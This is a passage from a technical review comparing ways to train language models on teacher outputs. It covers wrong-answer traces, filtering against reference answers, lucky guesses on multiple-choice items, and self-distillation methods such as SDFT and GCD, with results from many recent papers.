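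Familiarity does not seem to be the main cause, because students did not do especially well when trained on their own wrong-answer traces. Gemma-2-2B scored 15% on MATH after training on its own traces, compared with 17% for human solutions and 19% for the larger Gemma's wrong-answer traces. The larger model's traces probably contained more sound steps than the smaller model's. Qwen also did worse with its own traces than with human solutions (54% against 56%), while Llama did one point better with its own.

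All of these traces were off-policy, including the student's own, which the researchers generated before training. If the third step of a trace is wrong, the student learns to write that step and continue from it as if it were correct. The target doesn't mark where the reasoning failed. In on-policy training, however, a teacher may help even on problems it cannot solve.

### Structure and content in longer traces

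Reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they check their work and go back to try other approaches. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged such traces in different ways to see what a student learns from them. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before training. It averaged 66.3% after training on 4,618 right-answer traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and 63.1% when trained instead on the same number of wrong-answer traces.

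Li and colleagues then kept the right-answer traces but replaced 70% of the digits with random ones. Training on the resulting nonsense arithmetic still gave 62.0%. Changes to the structure of the argument did more harm. Shuffling all the steps gave 56.1%, deleting them and leaving only the final write-up gave 49.5%, and the heaviest insertion of extra steps gave 44.5%. Content still mattered, because the average fell to 2.7% when the researchers randomised every digit, so the paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content does not, is an overstatement.

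In the closest follow-up to Chandra and colleagues, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher, Qwen3-4B, attempted 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each and was right on 46% of the 48,000 attempts. Students trained only on the wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained only on the right ones, averaged over four students and two loss functions. With the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 43.2% after training on wrong attempts and to 42.8% after training on right ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 17.5% to 26.7% with wrong attempts and to 29.2% with right ones.

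Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on wrong solutions, yet its accuracy on the same problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, so the student had not simply memorised the wrong answers.

Their explanation is that long traces mainly teach a student to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work. In support, they found that larger Qwen students gained about as much from a few hundred problems they could already solve as from 3,000 random ones. Wrong attempts also helped, though less as the number of right attempts grew. A student trained on 512 right attempts scored 20.4%, and adding five times as many wrong ones raised its score to 26.4%.

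Yu and colleagues caution that many of the teacher's wrong attempts were nearly correct. In one, the teacher starts a product at the second term instead of the first but does everything else correctly. Their results therefore agree with those for ordinary wrong-answer traces and provide little evidence about wholly flawed reasoning. They also did not compare either kind of trace with human solutions to the same problems.

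Models trained from scratch lack most of the knowledge that a pretrained student could fall back on. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial word problems, pairing each problem and its correct answer with the reasoning for a different problem. The models still answered 82% of test problems correctly, mostly because they could solve the short ones. On problems with 15 operations, they scored 19.9%, against 98.8% for a model trained on each problem's own reasoning. On problems longer than any in training, they scored about 17%, little better than always answering zero.

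*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports the opposite pattern. Models trained from scratch on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The tasks differed, and some may be easier than others to solve without using the written steps. The results of Puduppully and colleagues at least show that a student can score well on short problems and still fail on long ones.

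### Harder questions and marking errors

Teachers fail more often on hard questions, so wrong-answer traces usually cover harder questions than right-answer traces. This can distort comparisons between training on the two. In *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.3% on LiveCodeBench after training on 151,251 incorrect programs and 47.0% after training on the same number of correct ones. The incorrect programs came from harder problems, which may explain the higher score.

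The same bias probably affects several of the results above. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a problem the teacher never solved contributed 16 wrong attempts and no right ones. On GSM8K, Chandra and colleagues drew right-answer traces at random from a pool of 6,913, while the 594 wrong-answer traces could come only from problems the teacher sometimes failed. This difference could explain why the wrong-answer traces did slightly better on GSM8K.

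Differences in dataset size can also make it harder to compare filtered and unfiltered training. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition, while one trained only on the 421 traces with right answers scored 43.3%. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large and included long attempts at hard problems, which the filter had removed from the smaller set.

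Some answers marked wrong are actually correct. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that mathematics traces with wrong answers transferred much better to other subjects than traces with right answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on wrong-answer traces and 61.0% after training on right-answer traces, with almost no difference in mathematics. But when the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in 3,660 wrong-answer traces, it attributed 2,599 (71%) to a faulty reference answer or a checker that misread a correct one. If Gemini's classifications are roughly right, most of the answers in that training set were correct.

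Tian and colleagues' second experiment, which used traces for MMLU questions, is a cleaner test because Gemini attributed only 23% of the errors to marking. Compared with training on right-answer traces, training on wrong-answer traces lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on general reasoning by 2.8 points and raised its mathematics average by 3.6. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students lost four to five points on general reasoning and gained nothing in mathematics. Training on wrong answers therefore does not reliably improve transfer to other subjects.

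### When the student lacks the knowledge

The finding did not carry over to software repair. *Co-PatcheR* (2025) trained small models to fix bugs and found that including traces with wrong answers made the models worse. The paper suggests that models see plenty of ordinary mathematics in pretraining, so mathematics traces mainly need to teach a way of working. Bug fixing is less common in that data, so a small model has to learn the correct content from its training examples.

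This explanation is untested, but it fits the Countdown results, where students began with almost no ability and did far better when trained on traces that reached right answers. It suggests that developers should be most cautious about traces with wrong answers when the student is learning something new, even if the teacher's reasoning looks orderly.

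## Keeping only the teacher outputs that match known answers

A developer can use reference answers to check a teacher's solutions rather than as training targets. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the teacher attempts each question several times, a program compares each final answer with the reference, and the student trains only on the attempts that match. The student therefore learns from full reasoning even when the reference gives only a final answer.

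The method has two weaknesses. Questions that the teacher never solves drop out of the training set, and bad reasoning gets in whenever it happens to end in the right answer.

### Which questions survive

Suppose a teacher is right on 55% of its attempts and makes eight attempts at each question. If every attempt at every question has the same 55% chance, all eight fail with probability 0.45⁸, or about 0.0017, so the developer has at least one correct solution for about 99.8% of the questions.

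But a teacher that always solves half the questions and has a 10% chance of solving each of the others per attempt is also right 55% of the time. It fails all eight attempts at a hard question with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct solution, is 78%, and all the missing questions are hard. If the developer keeps every correct attempt, an easy question contributes eight solutions and a hard one 0.8 on average, so 91% of the training set comes from the easy half. Keeping one solution per question lowers that to 64%.

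Real teachers seem closer to the second case. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini et al., 2025) sampled 35 solutions to each MATH training problem from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The samples included a correct solution for 81% of the problems. At least 52% of all attempts were right, so 35 attempts would have solved practically every problem if all were equally hard.

Recovering some of the hard questions can help. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) took 32,737 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at most once in four tries. Injecting random embeddings varied the model's attempts and produced correct solutions to more of these problems. Training on this larger set of solutions gave a score 1.66 points higher than training on correct solutions collected the ordinary way.

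Parts of failed attempts can also be used for training. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair software, where an attempt passes if the patched program passes its tests. Discarding failed attempts improved the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%. They then kept the failed attempts and had another model judge each step. The student saw the bad steps as context but did not train on them, so it could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. This improved the share by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

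Filtering may not be worthwhile when the teacher is strong. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on training data for reasoning, mostly with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. None of the many methods tried for filtering the teacher's answers gave a significant improvement. Sampling several answers per question, which made the dataset at least 16 times larger, did help.

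### Answers that pass by luck

On a five-option question, a blind guess is right one time in five. A teacher that knows 38% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 50%. Of the attempts that pass, a quarter are guesses:

`lucky share = (0.62 × 0.2) / (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25`

More attempts make this worse. With up to five independent tries, the chance of guessing the right option at least once rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

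| Tries per question | Questions with a passing answer | Share of those that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 52% |
| 8 | 90% | 58% |

The teacher knows the answers to 38% of the questions, and these pass on the first try, so all of the extra coverage comes from guessing. High coverage on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that the training set is good.

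This may be what went wrong in one experiment by Ren and colleagues. They gave Mistral-7B up to five tries at each training question and kept one randomly chosen answer that passed. They also made a second set that used the human solution where all five tries failed. The table gives Mistral's test accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Before training | Human solutions | Own checked answers | Own checked answers, human solutions for the rest |
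|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (five options) | 50.4 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 22.7 |
| GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 44.9 | 49.1 |

As training targets, Mistral's own answers beat the human solutions on both mathematics tasks but did worse by more than nine points on ECQA. The loss of questions with no passing answer probably isn't the main reason, because filling those gaps with human solutions did not raise the ECQA score. Ren and colleagues read the passing ECQA answers and found that many did not come from sound reasoning. A blind guess almost never passes in algebra, because the answer is a number.

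The calculation matches Mistral's starting accuracy on ECQA, but it only illustrates the problem. A real model can often rule out some options, which makes lucky passes more common. It can also give the same wrong option five times, which makes them rarer. Nobody counted how many of Mistral's passing answers were guesses.

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) checked a teacher's reasoning by hand on questions about dates and found that 28% of the outputs that matched the known answer had wrong reasoning, compared with the 17% that random guessing would produce. But removing these examples made the students 5 to 11% worse. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between the quality and the number of examples, so a correct answer with wrong reasoning may be better than no example when the training set is small.

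Some developers avoid the problem by dropping questions that are easy to guess. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing yes/no and multiple-choice questions, questions with only a few plausible answers (such as the rank of a matrix) and questions with unusually common answers, such as 0 or 1. The developers were selecting questions for reinforcement learning and were concerned that the model would learn to guess within its reasoning.

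Another option is to require repeated success. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) checks answers and also favors questions on which the model's attempts agree. In the five-option example, a guesser gets at least four of five tries right less than 1% of the time, so requiring four would cut the share of lucky passes from about half to about 1%. But a teacher that really solves hard problems 40% of the time would pass on only 9% of them, so the stricter filter loses more of the hard questions.

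The check also covers only the answer, while the student trains on the whole text. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), one solution that passes correctly calculates that someone can paint a fifth of a wall in nine minutes, then goes off topic to discuss spelling.

A checker can also reject correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that matching text against short reference answers rejected 37 to 39% of the correct answers on one set of factual questions. In reinforcement learning, these rejections taught a Llama model to decline 70% of new questions. Filtering for SFT should be less harmful because the student never trains on rejected answers, but whole kinds of question could still disappear from the training set.

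### More attempts from a weaker teacher

Because the filter removes most wrong answers, the teacher's accuracy matters less than the number of questions it can eventually solve. A weak teacher that takes little compute to run may therefore produce more useful training data than a strong one given the same total compute.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with two Gemma 2 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The smaller model uses about a third of the computation per token, so it can make three attempts with the computation the larger model needs for one. They compared three attempts by the smaller model with one by the larger, and 30 with 10, and kept only solutions whose final answer was right. The table shows how the smaller model's data differed from the larger model's.

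| Measure | MATH, 3 v 1 attempts | MATH, 30 v 10 | GSM8K, 3 v 1 | GSM8K, 30 v 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11 points | +6 points | +8 points | +1 point |
| Different correct solutions per question | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |

The smaller model also had more false positives, meaning solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. Their share was seven percentage points higher on MATH and two points higher on GSM8K. These figures are rough because they come from the researchers' ratings of 50 solutions per model, but Gemini 1.5 Pro gave similar results when it rated a sample of 500.

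Despite the extra false positives, the smaller model's data usually produced better students. On MATH, three Gemma students showed relative gains of between 2% and 6%. These gains are modest, since 6% of a score of 30 is only 1.8 points. Even the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. The one tie was on GSM8K, where the smaller model did no better when trained on its own 30 attempts than on the larger model's ten. Students trained on the smaller model's data didn't produce more false positives, according to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

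The result held for a pair of Llama models, where switching to the weaker teacher raised three students' MATH scores from 5.6 to 7.2, 31.6 to 33.2 and 36.4 to 38.2. The gains were larger for commercial models matched by price. One attempt per problem by Gemini 1.5 Pro cost as much as 35 by Flash, and switching to Flash's solutions gave relative gains of 11 to 32%. Five Flash attempts per problem, at a seventh of the price, still gave gains of 6 to 19%. Results on code were mixed.

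The smaller model's advantage comes from making more attempts. When each Gemma teacher made one attempt per problem, the larger model's data was better. In a separate test, the researchers kept every question the smaller model had solved but only one solution to each. Students trained on this data did worse than those trained on all the solutions. Students trained only on the questions the smaller model had solved in a single attempt did worse still. Having more questions and having several solutions to each both seem to help.

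The comparison with ground truth is less informative. Bansal and colleagues also trained each student on the datasets' human-written solutions, but they plotted those results without giving the scores, and their analysis is about which teacher to choose.

The weaker teacher's advantage also depends on the reference answers. Without filtering, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models were wrong, and students trained on the larger model's data did slightly better. When a language model judged the solutions instead, about 25% of those kept were still wrong, and the larger model's data remained slightly ahead. However, the smaller model's solutions were judged by the weaker of two Gemini models, to keep costs equal. Extra attempts are most useful when a reliable filter can remove the bad ones. Flash still beat Pro without reference answers, but for two of the three students, five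 unfiltered Flash attempts were better than 35.

### Filtered reasoning against plain labels

On tasks with only a few possible answers, the obvious alternative to training on filtered reasoning is to train on the labels themselves. Two 2026 experiments compared these approaches.

In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a student, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, to decide whether each contract in a set supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of the same 17 statements. The student was right 74.7% of the time before training, 89.6% after training on the verdicts alone, and only 79.7% after training on reasoning that reached the right verdict. Training on the reasoning also took almost four times as much computing time.

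The filtered set included 96.5% of the training examples, so low coverage doesn't explain the gap. Some of the correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses, however. One attempt each by the student and a larger Gemma model covered 86.2%, and most of the rest came from giving the student 32 more tries at questions it had first got wrong. With three possible verdicts, even a random guesser would almost always get the right one at least once in 32 tries. But only 17% of the final training examples came from these retries, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

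The researchers also measured whether the student cited the right passages when asked for evidence. Training on bare verdicts gave an F1 score of 0.564 and training on filtered reasoning gave 0.556, both up from 0.493 before training. The near tie is surprising because only the filtered examples contained citations. The student probably already knew how to find evidence and mainly needed to learn to reach the right verdict. The experiment used one dataset and one training run per method, so Nayakanti and colleagues don't claim that either method is better in general.

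Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, tested a filter on the combined answers of three teachers. The student had to judge whether claims about restaurants were supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and to decide whether to answer or decline requests for recommendations. Feng trained a small classifier on 353 human-labelled examples to estimate whether a teacher's decision was right, then filtered the answers to all 4,330 training questions using these estimates instead of checking each answer against a reference.

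All the methods used the same questions, the same 64-million-parameter student and the same number of training updates. The table shows averages over three runs. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the five labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The last column shows how often the student gave a verdict or recommendation when the evidence was inadequate.

| Training targets | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Unjustified answers |
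|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.434 |
| All three teachers, unfiltered | 0.468 | 0.345 | 0.632 |
| Teachers, filtered | 0.660 | 0.530 | 0.135 |
| Teachers, filtered and weighted by estimated correctness | 0.634 | 0.477 | 0.135 |

Filtering greatly improved the teachers' data and gave the highest accuracy, but training on the dataset's labels gave the best balance across the five decisions. Weighting the remaining answers did not improve on filtering alone.

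Accuracy alone does not show how badly the weighted student failed. The student never correctly identified a refuted claim, and in two runs it judged all 167 test claims as lacking evidence. That verdict is correct for 89 of them, so a student can score 53% on claims without distinguishing between them. The decision threshold of 0.55 contributed in those two runs, where the highest probabilities for a definite verdict were 0.542 and 0.545.

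The filter may have contributed too. The dataset labels 1,122 of the training claims as refuted and 1,182 as lacking evidence. After filtering, the training decisions were 815 refuted and 1,491 lacking evidence. This is the coverage problem again, since one kind of answer disappeared more than the others. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the student trained on unfiltered answers never identified a refuted claim either.

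There are other reasons to be cautious about Feng's results. Most of the "dataset labels" were not human judgements, and Feng could not fully trace how they were made. The classifier's accuracy on those examples is also unknown, and the test had only 267 questions. A human review of 20 definite answers per method found that the evidence supported seven from the student trained on dataset labels, four from the filtered student and none from the weighted student. The samples covered different questions, so we can't tell from them which method gives better-supported answers.

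### Agreement as a substitute for reference answers

A developer without reference answers can keep the teacher's most common answer instead. This removes scattered mistakes better than repeated ones, as does keeping only the labels that several models agree on unanimously.

In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher could read a document related to each mathematics question. The teacher made eight attempts at each question. If at least four gave the same answer, the student trained on those attempts. Otherwise, it skipped the question.

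The main control trained on all the teacher's attempts, whether or not they agreed. When scored on the most common of eight answers to each question, the untrained model averaged 20.2% across four public mathematics benchmarks, the control 32.3% and the filtered student 35.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the teacher's full reasoning, and the filter added about three points. When each model gave one answer per question, using its most probable text, the filtered student scored 40.0% and the control 40.3%. The filter seems to have made the student more consistent without making its most probable answer more accurate.

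On 50 new questions of the same kind as the training set, the filtered student scored 62% and the control 54%, a difference of only four answers. The answer key was the consensus of a larger Qwen model, not verified ground truth.

This was a favourable test of agreement in one respect, because Stein and colleagues had already discarded questions on which fewer than five of eight teacher attempts agreed. Even the control therefore trained on questions the teacher answered fairly consistently. In a preliminary experiment where the model wrote its own questions during training, the same filtered method averaged 29.8%. Stein and colleagues suggest that harder or less familiar questions may lead the teacher to agree on wrong answers more often.

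*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined repeated attempts by a Qwen mathematics model and found some problems that it usually got wrong, with nearly the same wrong answer each time. If a teacher gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, at least four of its eight attempts will give that answer in about 83% of cases. Checking against reference answers would reject all of these attempts, but filtering by agreement would usually keep them and so train the student on the mistake.

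## A model taught by itself with the answer in view

Stein and colleagues used a copy of the student as the teacher and also gave the copy a document to read. A developer with reference answers can similarly make a better-informed teacher by putting each answer in the copy's prompt.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used this idea in a training method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), described in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. SDFT is a form of on-policy distillation in which the correct content comes from ground truth and the text comes from the student, so it could in principle offer both accuracy and familiarity. It offered both in the original experiments, but in later experiments the student learned very little from it on some tasks.

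### How SDFT works

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The informed copy sees the question, the reference answer and an instruction to write a response of its own. It doesn't write one. It goes through the student's answer and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The student's weights change so that its probabilities move towards the copy's.
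4. The copy's weights move 1 to 5% of the way towards the student's, so the copy slowly takes on what the student has learned.

Suppose the student has written "17 × 6 =" and gives 112 a probability of 0.60 and 102 a probability of 0.30. The copy, which has 102 in its prompt, gives 112 a probability of 0.02 and 102 a probability of 0.95. Training then makes 102 more likely and 112 less likely, even if the student goes on to write 112.

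On paper, the loss is the reverse KL divergence, added up over the student's answer:

`loss = Σ_t KL(student(· | x, y_before_t) ‖ copy(· | x, c, y_before_t))`

Here x is the question, c is the reference answer and y is the answer the student wrote. Minimising this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward for each token is the log of the ratio of the copy's probability to the student's. In the example, the reward is log(0.95/0.30), or about 1.2, for 102 and about −3.4 for 112. Reinforcement learning normally needs a separate reward, such as an automatic check of the answer, but here the reward comes from the reference answers.

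In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best. A likely reason is that reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it has little effect on answers the student considers very unlikely. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.999, while the copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient on the right answer's score then has a size of 0.90 with forward KL but only about 0.009 with reverse KL, a hundred times smaller.

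### An accurate copy that stays close to the student

SDFT assumes that the informed copy behaves like the best version of the student that training could reach without changing it much. The copy therefore has to be accurate and keep its probabilities close to the student's.

Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-use task, where the model must produce the right call from a tool's documentation and a user's request. The model solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% with the reference call in its prompt. Because it could have reached 100% by copying the call, the researchers also read 50 of its reasoning traces and found them all valid. With the call in its prompt, the model's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same references.

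These checks used good reference answers. The copy has no independent way to detect a wrong reference, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy references to future work.

### Where SDFT beat the reference answers

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on one skill at a time. The score for older abilities is an average over six general benchmarks, on which the model scored 65.5 before this training.

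| Skill | Untrained | SFT | SDFT | Older abilities after SFT | Older abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT did better than SFT on every skill and preserved nearly all of the older abilities. The largest difference was in instruction following after science training, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with SFT and to 66.8 with SDFT. The science references were GPT-4o solutions that reached the right answer, so part of SFT's damage may come from training on another model's text.

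On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but four points better with the 7-billion one and seven points better with the 14-billion one. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this trend to larger models being better at using the information in their prompts. Koh and colleagues' informed copies had at most 3 billion parameters, and their low accuracy fits this explanation.

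Having the student write the text also mattered. On tool use, training the student on answers that the informed copy had written in advance worked better than SFT on the references but not as well as SDFT.

In one experiment, training on ground truth lowered the student's accuracy. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on the medical questions before training. The reference answers contained no reasoning, and SFT on them lowered the score to 23.5% and shortened the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT used the same references but raised the score to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens. The student never trained on the references directly under SDFT, so training pushed it much less toward leaving out its reasoning.

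SDFT also taught new facts. The researchers took Wikipedia articles about nine natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write about 100 questions on each. The informed copy saw the article as well as the answer. The table gives the percentage of new questions answered correctly. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the articles but don't name the events.

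| Method | All details right | Partly right, nothing wrong | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long, because the student has to write an answer at every step. Students also picked up phrases that made sense only for the teacher copy, such as "Based on the text...", when they had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this. The method worked poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as turning an ordinary model into one that writes out its reasoning.

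### Where SDFT fell behind

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An et al., 2026) compared SFT and SDFT on tool use and three sets of science questions, using four student models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. SDFT did worse than SFT in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and student.

They also tested the students on recent news, using questions about events after the students' training data ended. The table gives the tool-use and news results, plus averages on five general benchmarks that measure older abilities.

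| Task | Student | Untrained | SFT | SDFT | Older abilities: untrained | After SFT | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 | 66.0 | 35.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
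| News | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 | 36.75 | 10.25 | 64.4 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0 | 35.5 | 7.75 | 62.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.25 | 48.25 | 5.75 | 66.0 | 60.5 | 65.1 |

On news, the students learned between a third and half of the answers with SFT and a tenth or less with SDFT. SDFT preserved older abilities better on all three models, but Zhu and colleagues point out that this is of little use when the student has learned so little.

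Llama's tool-use result shows most clearly why a method shouldn't be judged by retention alone. SDFT left Llama's older abilities exactly as good as before but made it 17 points worse at the task it was supposed to learn. The result was similar over five training runs, so it wasn't due to one unlucky run, though a setting that suited Llama badly could still be responsible. SDFT was a reasonable trade for Qwen3-4B, which scored two points lower on tool use than with SFT, a difference of only two of the 97 test questions, and retained 3.4 points more of its older abilities.

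A third group, Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), compared the methods on the original paper's tool-use and science tasks. Their paper, *iSDFT*, tests a modified version of SDFT, with the standard methods as baselines.

| Student | Tool use, SFT | Tool use, SDFT | Science, SFT | Science, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.8 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 58.7 | 55.6 | 52.4 | 66.0 |
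| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.9 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 47.4 | 50.5 | 11.2 | 13.6 |

The tool-use results support the idea that size matters, since SDFT won with both 7-billion-parameter students and lost with both smaller ones. The science results don't follow this pattern. The four-point lead that Shenfeld and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B disappeared, while the small Gemma model gained almost 14 points from SDFT. The lead could have disappeared because Khamis and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, whereas the original paper tuned each method separately.

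### Copies that can't use the answer

SDFT can fail if the informed copy is too weak to learn from its prompt. Its probabilities are then little better than the student's, however good the reference is.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, measured how much a full worked solution helped the small model Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. Putting the solution in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 25% to 75% on 13 problems that it solved sometimes, but less than half the time, without help. On 57 problems that it never solved unaided, the solution raised its accuracy to only 17.5%. The copy given the solution was therefore a poor teacher on most of the problems that the student could not solve alone, which were the ones where it most needed help.

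A developer can measure this before training by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the reference in its prompt. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* reports that this gap is linearly related to the student's improvement, across several model families and kinds of extra information. If the gap is small, SDFT is unlikely to improve the student enough to justify the training.

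### Capable copies and mistaken text

Even a copy that can use the answer well may give bad guidance once the student has made a mistake. *What are the problems with self-distillation?* (2026), a technical note, gives an example from Harry Partridge. The correct answer is 7, but the student writes that the answer might be 3. The copy gives 3 a low probability, which is useful. But after that, it has to continue a text that has already contradicted the answer in its prompt. The most plausible continuation may be what a confused writer would write, and the student learns to imitate that.

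The note also describes a training run in which students began to end otherwise normal answers with a remark that this had been a demonstration of an example answer. Such a remark is a sensible way to continue a text that conflicts with the reference, but it is useless to a student. If the mistake comes early in a long answer, most of the tokens the copy scores come after it.

Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this matters, using mostly separate, larger teachers that did not see the answers. They trained a student only on problems it often failed. Its accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though training kept moving its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The same procedure raised a weaker student's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems. The evidence is that accuracy fell consistently; the size of the loss is uncertain because the main test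 had only 30 problems and repeated runs varied widely.

There is also evidence that scoring mistaken text is worthwhile. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, describes an experiment in which a teacher's scores helped mainly on the student's wrong attempts and were mostly noise on the right ones. Both findings could be true if the scores are useful around the mistake and get worse afterwards.

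One remedy is to show the copy something closer to the student's text than a reference solution is. In another experiment that Robert and Qader describe, the copy saw a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones in the student's style. Students trained this way scored 5.27 points higher than students whose copy saw the reference solution. The reference solution had changed the copy's probabilities throughout the answer, including at steps the student had got right. The critique is close to the minimal correction that Ren and colleagues used for SFT and has the same weakness, since another model has to find the mistake.

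### Soft targets along the reference answer

Zhu and colleagues avoid mistaken text by not using the student's answers at all. Their method, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), keeps the informed copy but runs both models along the reference answer. At each position, the student learns to match the copy's probabilities for the next token:

`loss = (1/T) Σ_t KL(copy(· | x, y*, y*_before_t) ‖ student(· | x, y*_before_t))`

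Here y* is the reference answer and T is its length in tokens. The copy's prompt contains the whole reference and an instruction to repeat it. SFT uses the same text with hard targets, whereas GCD's soft targets can leave some probability for other reasonable wordings, such as "weight" where the reference has "mass". GCD doesn't generate new text during training, so it takes less compute than SDFT.

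Zhu and colleagues examined positions where the copy was not confident of the reference token. On average, the untrained student gave that token a probability of 0.10 and the copy gave it 0.55. At a position with these values, the gradient on the token's score would be 0.90 with SFT and 0.45 with GCD. After training, the SFT student gave the reference token 0.94 and the GCD student gave it 0.86. The GCD student also kept more than twice as much probability as the SFT student on the copy's preferred alternatives.

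GCD averaged 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than SFT over tool use and science for all four students. Its largest gains were on tool use, where Qwen3-4B scored 71.1%, compared with 62.9% with SFT. On news, the three students scored 38.0%, 38.75% and 45.75% with GCD. Two of them did better than with SFT, and Llama did worse. These differences are 5 to 13 questions out of 400, so GCD and SFT seem about equally good at teaching new facts.

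On tool use, GCD improved on SFT by more than five points with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student. Label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, improved on SFT by at most about three points with the same student, and did worse than SFT at some settings. Soft targets alone therefore do not explain GCD's advantage, and it seems to matter which alternatives keep their probability.

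The direction of the KL divergence mattered even more. With reverse KL, the same student's news score fell from 38% to 11%. This is consistent with the earlier gradient calculation, because a student that has not been trained on an event initially gives the right answer almost no probability.

GCD did little to prevent forgetting. After training on news, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 36.5, almost exactly as far as with SFT. None of the students was a reasoning model. If the references contained only answers, GCD would probably teach a reasoning model to skip its working, as SFT did with Olmo, because the student still trains on the reference text.

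### Why the papers disagree about new facts

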